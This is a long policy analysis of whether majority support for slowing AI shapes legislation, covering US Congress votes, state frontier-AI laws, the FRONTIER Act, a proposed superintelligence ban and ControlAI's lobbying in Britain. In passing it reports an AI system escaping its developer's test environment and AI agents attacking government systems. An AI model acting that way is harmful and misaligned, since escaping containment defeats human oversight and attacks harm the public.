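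A statewide vote would test support for slowing AI better than more votes in towns with a disputed project. Campaigners in Ohio want the 2027 ballot to include a constitutional amendment banning data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. November's record turnout made that harder by raising the number of signatures they need, which depends on the number of votes in the last governor's race. If the local disputes are mainly about land, support for the amendment should be clearly higher in counties where companies want to build. Equally strong support in counties with no proposed site would suggest a broader concern, but that could be AI or electricity prices, so researchers would still need to ask those voters about AI.

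## Do legislators act on a majority view that few voters treat as a priority?

Legislators act on such a view only some of the time, and less often when the public isn't paying attention. Most voters wanted more AI regulation, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law regulating frontier AI. The one federal bill that would pause frontier AI development hadn't come to a vote. The actions of state officials, companies and the president explain what happened to the main AI proposals better than voters' views do.

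### How often does policy match majority opinion?

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) used national surveys to estimate public opinion in each state on 39 policy questions in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. State policy matched the majority view only about half the time, no better than chance.

States were still more likely to have a policy if more of their residents supported it. Suppose 55% of people in one state and 75% in another want the same law, and only the second state passes it. The states are responding to opinion, but the first is still going against its majority. Policy matched opinion more closely on salient issues. This suggests that legislators are less likely to act on majority support for an AI slowdown, because the issue has low salience.

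Matsusaka (2024) studied individual legislators in nine states where citizens can collect signatures to force a public vote on a new law. The results of these public votes show what voters in each district thought of the law. Across 32 such laws and 4,094 votes by legislators, the legislators sided with their district's majority 66% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had voted at random. Even this doesn't prove that public opinion influenced their votes, since people tend to elect legislators who already agree with them.

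### Business influence and public attention

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", meaning that companies have more influence over rules that the public ignores. The book compares France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. Takeovers can lead to layoffs, but few voters follow the rules that govern them. Organized managers largely got to write those rules, mainly because of their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, and much less because of campaign donations.

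Ten years later, *Quiet politics in tumultuous times* found that low-profile lobbying was still doing well in an era of populism.

AI is a mixed case because presidents and chief executives argue about it on the evening news, but hardly anyone follows which models a bill covers or how quickly a company must report an accident. If Culpepper is right, we should expect companies to often lose the public argument over whether to have rules but do well in negotiations over what they contain.

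### Opinions that an opponent could awaken

Legislators may also worry about opinions that voters don't have yet, as the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). A legislator who casts an unpopular vote on an obscure issue may be safe today, but a future opponent can tell voters about it. The danger is greatest if people notice a harmful effect, can connect it to something the government did, and can find their representative's name on a recorded vote.

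Denise, the invented voter from Ohio, didn't know in November that her House candidate opposed any slowdown of AI. If an AI system shut down her mother's hospital in 2028, she could learn the candidate's position from a 30-second advertisement.

Suppose a district has 60,000 voters who want AI slowed, but almost none of them votes on the issue. Their representative thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance of an AI disaster before the next election. If one happens, an opponent's advertisements about the representative's vote against slowing AI would win over 5% of those voters, or 3,000 people. The expected loss is 300 votes, which might make a cautious politician reconsider.

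The argument also suggests that legislators can protect themselves by never holding the vote. If a bill dies in committee, an opponent has no vote to use in an advertisement.

Arnold's account is hard to test because it can explain both action and inaction when there is no visible public pressure. But it implies that legislators would behave differently when an issue gets its own recorded vote than when it is buried in a larger bill.

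### Politicians who misjudge their constituents

Fear of voters makes legislators follow public opinion only if they know what it is, and often they don't. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) compared state politicians' guesses about how many of their constituents supported particular policies with estimates from large opinion surveys. The guesses came from 3,765 surveys collected in 2012 and 2014. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, by more than 20 percentage points on issues such as gun control.

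Republican politicians made the largest errors. Even in districts where most people favored same-sex marriage, they thought on average that their constituents opposed it by 3 to 1. One likely reason is that politicians learn about opinion from the people who contact them. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans.

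Pilet et al. (2023) found the same conservative bias in a majority of the 866 politicians they interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. A guest on a Niskanen Center podcast described a later study that gave less support to a general conservative bias but found that elites tend to assume the public agrees with them.

That second error could matter more for AI, since a slowdown isn't clearly a liberal or conservative cause. A legislator who is excited about AI may assume that voters are too. But legislators could neglect the issue even if they judge voters correctly. Few senior congressional staff expected AI to be among voters' top issues, and polls suggest they were right.

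### Background checks for gun buyers

Universal background checks for gun buyers are a well-known example of a popular proposal that Congress hasn't passed. For more than a decade, polls have found that 80% to 90% of Americans support them. Federal law requires licensed dealers to run checks but exempts many private sales.

In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, the Senate voted 54 to 46 for a bill to extend background checks to more gun sales, short of the 60 votes it needed. The House passed broader bills in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate never voted on either. The law that followed the Uvalde shooting in 2022 tightened checks on buyers under 21 but didn't require them for all private sales.

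The usual explanation is that opponents of gun control care more about the issue than supporters do. Many opponents belong to organizations, call their representatives and choose candidates based on gun policy, while most supporters of background checks choose candidates for other reasons. A Republican senator who votes for the checks risks losing committed voters in the next primary and may gain almost none in return. Politicians also hear mostly from opponents, so they may not realize how few there are.

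Intensity is only part of the explanation, however. A majority of senators voted for the 2013 bill, but it fell short of the 60 votes it needed under Senate rules. Support was also weaker than polls suggested. When Nevada and Maine held referendums on background checks in 2016, the measure passed in Nevada with just over 50% of the vote and failed in Maine with 48%. Voters there had heard a campaign against the proposal and were voting on a specific text.

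Few Americans strongly oppose an AI pause, so a legislator who supports one has no large bloc of angry voters to fear. The opposition is mostly companies, donors and the president. But gun-control supporters have had national organizations for decades and still haven't won this law, and a 60% majority can lose much less support during a campaign than an 85% majority before it stops being a majority.

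### The Senate's 99–1 vote

Congress's most lopsided vote on AI came on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the House's 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill.

This outcome fits public opinion, since most people want more regulation, but organized groups had also fought the provision. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, an open letter from 260 state legislators, asked the Senate to take it out. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected as well, and a senator could ignore a poll more easily than a letter from the governor of their own state and party. These state officials had reasons of their own to object, because the moratorium would have taken away their power to make and enforce laws.

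The margin also overstates how many senators disliked the idea. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the effort to keep the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clear that his side would lose. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed with Cruz on a weaker five-year version but then withdrew her support, citing concerns about children and about musicians, whom a Tennessee law protects from AI imitations. Her reversal probably decided the outcome, and it looks more like a response to Tennessee's interests than to national polls.

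The vote was so close to unanimous that it is almost useless for measuring the effect of public opinion. Researchers would normally check whether senators from states with stronger opposition to the moratorium were more likely to vote against it, but they can't make that comparison when 99 senators voted the same way.

The difference between the two chambers gives Arnold's argument some support. In the House, the moratorium was a short passage in a bill of about 1,000 pages, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said afterwards that she hadn't known it was there. In the Senate, members had to vote on it separately. Future opponents could easily have accused a senator who voted to keep it of protecting technology companies from child-safety laws. But the Senate also had several more weeks to hear from angry state officials, so the form of the vote may not have been the main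 reason the chambers acted differently.

CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Republicans in Congress had failed several times to override state laws. In late 2025, Republican leaders tried to do so through the annual defense bill. The Institute for Family Studies then published its poll showing a majority against the idea, but Republican governors and state lawmakers were again among the opponents, so the result is just as hard to attribute to the public.

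### Trump's order against state rules

Trump acted without Congress on December 11, 2025. In an executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order couldn't repeal any state law by itself.

Trump had no encouragement from polls to pursue the policy. But he can't run again, so he has less to fear from voters than a senator does, and he could pursue it without asking any Republican legislator to vote for it.

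The Senate's response suggests that much of the July majority depended on the circumstances. Six days after the order, a senator introduced a bill to deny it federal funds. AIP's *States’ Right to Regulate AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists nine Democrats and one independent as co-sponsors and no Republicans. In July, every Republican senator but one had voted to remove the moratorium.

Sponsoring a bill against a president of one's own party is a much bigger step than voting with 98 colleagues, so some Republicans may have disliked the order but kept quiet. But public opinion had hardly changed in those months, so loyalty to Trump seems to explain the lack of Republican sponsors better than voters' views on AI do.

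### California and New York

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a frontier AI law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December.

Both laws are in line with majority opinion, but opinion doesn't explain their content. A year before signing the California law, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and made them easier to sue. Polls showed majority support for that bill too. Much of the technology industry fought it, while the 2025 law was milder and had Anthropic's support. Californians' views of AI safety can't have changed enough in one year to explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

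CNBC reports that Hochul persuaded New York legislators to weaken the law's reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future supported the final version but still campaigned against Alex Bores, who had pushed for the stronger one.

Culpepper's theory would predict this pattern. The public wanted rules and got some, while the less visible details moved toward what the industry could accept. This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes, because Hochul may also have wanted to spare companies two conflicting sets of state rules.

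Neither law limits how fast a company may develop AI, although safety checks and reports could slightly delay some releases.

### The FRONTIER Act

The best-known bipartisan proposal in the outgoing Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more members of each party. The bill would require the largest frontier developers to publish information about their models, follow a written plan for managing risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It would also replace state rules on those subjects with a single national standard.

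The bill grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act, which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as the most serious bipartisan effort on AI so far. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

All six sponsors explained their reasons in the announcement. They mentioned catastrophic risks, competition with other countries and the difficulty of complying with different state laws, but not polls or messages from constituents. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an AI system that had escaped from its developer's test environment that week. Politicians seldom admit to following polls, so their silence isn't strong evidence that they ignored public opinion. Still, the incident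 and the state laws seem to have concerned them more.

The sponsors also didn't present the bill as a slowdown. Trahan said it would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive".

That position may be closer to majority opinion than it sounds. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between mandatory standards and a pause, they clearly preferred the standards, although the standards in that question sounded stricter than the bill. Congress has enacted neither. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. Like every unfinished bill, it will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

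### Bills that would slow AI

Most AI bills in Congress would regulate the technology without deliberately slowing it. The table lists five that people might confuse.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Effect on the pace of AI | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent), Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat) | Pauses advanced development and bans superintelligence | Unveiled September 2026, then still without a number |
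| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders, Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | Halts construction of new data centers | Proposed March 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sen. Josh Hawley (Republican) | Could delay some systems through federal testing | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | No limit | In two House committees since July 2026 |
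| Stop Rogue AI Act | Reps. Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | No limit, only voluntary guidelines | Introduced September 2026 |

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is the only one of the five that would stop companies from developing more powerful models. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models, and it would ban superintelligence permanently. A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty", which normally means the government dissolves it.

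Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. The bill would also ban systems with warning signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive people or modify themselves.

These definitions are broader than the ones in most polls. Bryson Gillette asked about AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. The bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people who support the ban in a poll might object if they learned that it could apply to the successor of a chatbot they already use. The poll that found majority support for the bill therefore doesn't show how voters would react to its full text.

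Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026). He is 85, so he probably isn't doing it to win another election. In *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026), he says that candidates have to start talking about the issue. He seems to be trying to make voters care more about AI rather than responding to pressure from voters who already do.

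Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. ITIF (2026) called a ban "a profound mistake" that would forgo medical breakthroughs and deprive families of lower costs. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the AI safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that his group preferred "a more measured approach".

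The data center bill would slow AI indirectly, by limiting computing power. It would stop new construction until Congress passed laws to protect jobs, the environment and electricity customers, and it would ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The bill is closer to the local disputes that voters already care about, but members of Congress who dislike a data center in their state or district can oppose that project without voting to halt them all.

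Hawley's bill is harder to classify. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a program to evaluate systems that could match humans in most fields or modify themselves to escape control. If testers found a serious danger, the model might come out late or not at all. The bill had one co-sponsor from each party and was not debated on the Senate floor.

### Calls, letters and petitions

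Field experiments cited by Broockman and Skovron found that a few dozen phone calls or a single district poll can change how a legislator votes. In Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose legislators to receive calls from constituents who supported a bill against bullying in schools. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. In New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave some legislators a poll of their own districts on a spending proposal, and those legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.

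These effects are surprisingly large, but they come from state legislatures and from issues on which members had heard little from anyone else. Members of Congress get far more calls, and on AI they also hear from well-funded lobbyists and the president. Even in the states, most legislators in one field experiment didn't care to learn what the public thought (Kalla 2018, *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*).

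No comparable experiment seems to have measured the effect of calls or letters about AI. The visible campaigns for the Sanders and Casar bill are small. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition the service forwards to Congress, had 271 signers. Amendment's *Pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, addressed to candidates, had 833. If no one signed both, they had 1,104 signers in total, or about 2.5 per House district.

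Thirty-six callers in every district would come to about 15,700 people, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the Americans who say AI is developing too fast. Campaigners could plausibly find that many. But 36 calls might not be enough, because members know that opponents can organize calls too, and a member who has publicly followed Trump's position would find it awkward to change course.

So far, the most effective letters have come from people with political power. The 260 state legislators who wrote about the moratorium campaign in the same places as the senators, might one day run against them, and know local donors. Industry groups have similar access. CNBC describes their election spending as a way to influence the AI bills in Congress, and points out that the cryptocurrency industry got a major bill passed after spending heavily in 2024. Crypto ranked at least as low among voters' concerns as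 AI does, so a group can evidently get a law through Congress without much public interest.

### What will the new Congress do?

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and plan many AI bills. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, lists protection from rising electricity costs, independent testing of advanced models, and clearer liability for companies whose AI causes harm, but no pause on AI development. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, named electricity costs as a priority, and Trahan will pursue testing and liability.

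The main obstacle is Trump, who has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats were on course for as many as 261 House seats, so they would need at least 29 House Republicans. In the Senate, they had 47 seats before the election and gained at least seven. If they lost none of their own, they would need up to 13 Republicans for an override and up to six to reach the 60 votes that most bills require.

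One reason to expect a law anyway is that each side could get something it wants. Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be the foundation of any AI bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said both parties disapproved of overriding state laws without replacing them. A deal could give companies one national standard and Democrats real testing requirements. Several leading AI companies have also asked for rules, which makes it harder for Republicans to call every rule an attack on the industry.

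Democrats could put AI provisions into a bill that Congress has to pass each year, such as the defense authorization bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode the veto. But most Republicans supported the rest of that bill, and they might insist on removing any AI provision before a new bill reached him.

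A disaster might also change Republican minds. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate". Investors seem to have taken the possibility seriously. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, although Reuters says doubts about the return on AI spending also contributed.

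Even without passing a law, Democrats can use their committees to make executives testify under oath, as Casar wants, and to demand records of incidents. If the hearings get news coverage, they could make AI more important to voters and weaken the industry's influence over the details of later bills.

The argument that Congress will not pass a strong law seems more persuasive for 2027 and 2028. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, argues that the threat of a veto is likely to push Congress toward light rules, which Cato would welcome. The forecast is plausible whether or not one shares that preference, because Republicans have little reason to defy Trump over an issue that few of their voters put first, and Democrats can satisfy most of their voters by acting on electricity bills.

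A modest law on testing and reporting could therefore pass, probably in exchange for limits on state laws. A mandatory pause is very unlikely before Trump leaves office in January 2029, unless an AI disaster turns a dozen or more Republican senators against him.

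## Is the pattern the same outside the United States?

The pattern looks much the same in Britain. In one poll, most Britons wanted to outlaw AI that is smarter than humans, but only about 1% name AI or technology as their country's most important issue. People in many other countries are also wary of AI, but the main international surveys cover concern or regulation, not the pace of development, so it's less clear that majorities elsewhere want a slowdown.

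### Do Britons want limits?

In January 2025, YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Sixty percent favored outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. The 60% is close to the American results on superintelligence, but the questions differed and the sponsor had an interest in the result.

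Britons share Americans' dislike of local data centers. Ipsos' *Over half of Britons oppose new data centres in their local area* (2026) describes a November poll in which respondents worried about energy bills, their communities and the environment. As in the United States, these worries don't show that people want AI itself slowed.

### AI in the Ipsos Issues Index

The polling firm Ipsos regularly asks people to name the most important issue facing Britain, then any other important issues. In *Issues Index August 2026* (2026), only 5 of 995 adults, or 1% after rounding, named AI or technology as the most important issue. Across both questions, 3% mentioned AI, placing it behind 19 other issues. By comparison, 42% mentioned immigration, 32% the economy, 21% inflation and 20% the health service.

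Gallup's 1% for technology in the United States is best compared with the British 3%, since both polls count every answer a person gives. The difference may not mean much, because so few people in either poll named technology.

Five percent of people in professional and managerial households mentioned AI, compared with none of the 117 people from skilled manual households. But the Britons who think about AI most may not be the strongest supporters of limiting it. In the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than other respondents did.

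Ipsos did the August interviews before the heads of the AI companies endorsed a slowdown. By November, immigration and inflation were tied as the biggest issue at 37%, according to Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026). AI was not among the top five, the lowest of which was at 17%.

As in the United States, some answers about work may reflect worry about AI. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, lets people select as many important issues as they like. The share who selected employment rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026, but nobody knows how much of that increase is due to AI. Only 11% named unemployment in the August Ipsos poll, which shows how much a list of options can raise an issue's score in Britain too.

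### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI has tried to win over politicians directly instead of waiting for voters to press them. The most detailed account is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by the forum user lgonza and a colleague. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, so their praise for the campaign deserves some caution.

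The campaign began in December 2024 with about three staff members and no contacts in Parliament. The staff asked lawmakers for meetings, explained why superintelligence might cause human extinction, and asked them to sign a statement. About half of those who hadn't already supported the cause signed after a meeting. By May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 of them in the UK Parliament and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. The 93 were split almost equally between the two chambers, so about 46 of the 650 elected members of the House of Commons, or 7%, had signed.

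The statement warns that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Signing it didn't commit anyone to a ban or a slowdown, so a lawmaker who only wants safety tests could sign it.

In September 2026, more than 70 members of the two chambers made a stronger request, asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence and seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that 15 former ministers signed. Fewer lawmakers signed this letter than signed the milder statement, but they may also have had less time to do so.

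Voters played only a small part in the campaign. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to lawmakers, which lgonza estimates produced 5 to 10 of the 125 signatures. The campaign shows that politicians will take up an issue few voters rank first, but it is poor evidence that they were responding to public opinion.

### What did the signatures achieve?

The campaign got AI extinction risk onto Parliament's agenda, and the House of Lords held two debates on it. In March 2026, a group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted the amendment with the organization's help.

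On September 8, Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI had written it, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Under the bill, offenders could go to prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. But bills from individual MPs rarely become law, because they get little debating time and usually lack the government's support. The government said it didn't support this one.

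Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the country had effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centers to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A company that trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks being sued by the owners, but that is not the same as a ban on training.

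In October, the government proposed its own addition to the cybersecurity bill, which would give it broad powers to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). ControlAI's campaign may have contributed to this proposal, as may the news that AI agents had attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from a House of Commons committee, still listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in Britain's AI safeguards.

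On November 30, Burnham said humans must always keep control of AI systems, but his government still didn't want a British AI law. A week later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models and wasn't something any one country could pass (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*).

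Reynolds's objection has some force. Most frontier companies are American, and Britain can restrict what they sell or build in Britain but can't do much about how fast they train models in California. A British government that wanted to slow AI would have to persuade other countries, especially the United States. But this limit doesn't explain why Britain couldn't pass a weaker law on testing or reporting, since California and New York have passed such laws on their own.

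### Asking the same questions in several countries

In early 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States about the growing use of AI in daily life. Futurism reports that no more than 30% of adults in any of the study's 25 countries, which included the United States, were more excited than concerned. Americans were among the most concerned, along with Italians, Australians and Brazilians.

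Around half of adults in richer countries such as Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about AI, compared with well under a fifth in some poorer countries. Where few people have heard much about AI, many would probably answer a question about pausing it without having a real opinion.

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment comes closer to a question about limits. People chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal covered AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and its aim was either "strengthening people's safety against AI harms" or "strengthening technological innovation in AI". At least 2,000 people took part in each country, recruited from online panels with quotas for age, gender and education.

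| Country | Preference for safety over innovation | Who should make the rules | National or international rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Among the strongest | Government | International |
| Germany | Among the strongest | Government | International |
| United States | Among the strongest | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Somewhat weaker | Technology firms, slightly | International |
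| South Africa | Somewhat weaker | No clear preference | International |
| India | Modest | No clear preference | International |
| China | Too small to rule out chance | Government | National |

People had to choose between two proposals, so agreement bias can't explain their preference for safety. But that preference is about the purpose of regulation, and someone could want rules that protect workers from AI while still wanting the technology to advance quickly.

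That caution applies most to China, the country that opponents of an American slowdown worry about. Chinese respondents leaned toward safety, but a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100 if they had no preference. Support for regulating AI in general was as high in China as in Britain and the United States. But Chinese respondents may be reluctant to criticize their government's priorities, and people who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than others. The results don't show whether the Chinese public would accept a slowdown.

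### How high does AI rank elsewhere?

The best evidence that AI can rank high among public concerns is a June 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria. According to GZERO Media (2026), just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The research firm Public First, which is separate from the American super PAC network of that name, ran the survey.

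That is about the same as the 35% of Americans who told AP-NORC that AI was among the most important issues for their vote. Both questions let people choose more than one concern. Ipsos and Gallup ask about problems "today," but Public First asked about the next five years, so people who expect AI to cause trouble later had a reason to include it.

Economic problems were the most commonly named concern in 71 of the 107 countries in the global study that Gallup published in February 2026. In the median country, 23% of people named the economy, 10% work, 8% politics and 7% safety. Gallup's summary gives no figure for AI, which competes with these concerns for attention. War or violence dominates the answers in countries that suffer from it, while people in richer and more stable countries often name politics. People complained about insecure or poor-quality jobs even where jobs were available,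 so here too some worry about AI may be counted under work.

In 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public action on AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. Respondents expected AI to worsen almost everything they cared about, including relationships, inequality and their children's job prospects. Its report, *On the Razor's Edge*, concludes that concern about AI was close to becoming mainstream. The 3% in Britain's Issues Index a year later suggests that this concern hadn't become mainstream there, at least by that measure.

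Two people from the foundation helped write *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The paper suggests that warnings of extinction haven't led to lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. None of these reasons is specific to Americans. The low priority people give AI therefore seems to be general, although only the British figures are closely comparable to Gallup's American ones.

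### Would another political system help?

Under proportional voting, parties win seats roughly in line with their share of the national vote, so a small group of voters who care most about one issue can elect its own representatives. The Netherlands has 150 seats in its lower house, and a party needs about 0.67% of the vote to win one. If 1% of Dutch voters chose a party because of AI alone, that party would get a seat. In Britain, where each of 650 districts elects only its top candidate, a party with 1% of the vote spread across the country would win no seats.

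The party could then bargain. Germany's Greens won less than 7% of the vote in 1998, but they joined the government and got a law to phase out nuclear power. A larger party loses little support by making such a concession if most of its voters agree with it or don't much care. An AI slowdown would meet that condition, since many people support it and few strongly oppose it. But a small party that favors the AI industry could use its place in a coalition in the same way.

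Proportional voting would therefore help the lukewarm majority only by first helping the committed minority. Denise, the invented Ohio voter, would still choose a party because of prices. If only 1% of voters put AI first, an AI party would also fall well short of the 5% of the vote that Germany normally requires to enter parliament.

Strong parties make it easier for a government to act on a majority view, but they also let a few leaders ignore one, as in Britain. When a party has a majority in the House of Commons, as Labour has had since 2024, its leaders can usually pass a law without help from the opposition, and no president can veto it. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, but more than two years later it hadn't delivered them.

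Those leaders hear far more from the industry than from its critics. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between British ministers and AI companies or their allies, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is a little unfair because ControlAI concentrated on ordinary members of Parliament, but those members have much less power than ministers.

A climate campaign shows that British leaders can be persuaded to act. Friends of the Earth started its Big Ask campaign in 2005, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. A motion in support was signed by 412 MPs, and the government announced a climate bill within 18 months. Parliament passed it in 2008. ControlAI has support from about a ninth as many MPs and far fewer letter writers, and it is asking for something that would be harder for Britain to do alone.

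The European Union has gone further than Britain or the US Congress in regulating AI. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that, among the major powers, the EU's approach is closest to what people in their experiment wanted. But EU officials and legislators negotiated those rules without an election fought over AI, and the rules don't limit how fast companies may develop it. Breese reports that no country had a law specifically on superintelligence as of October 2026.
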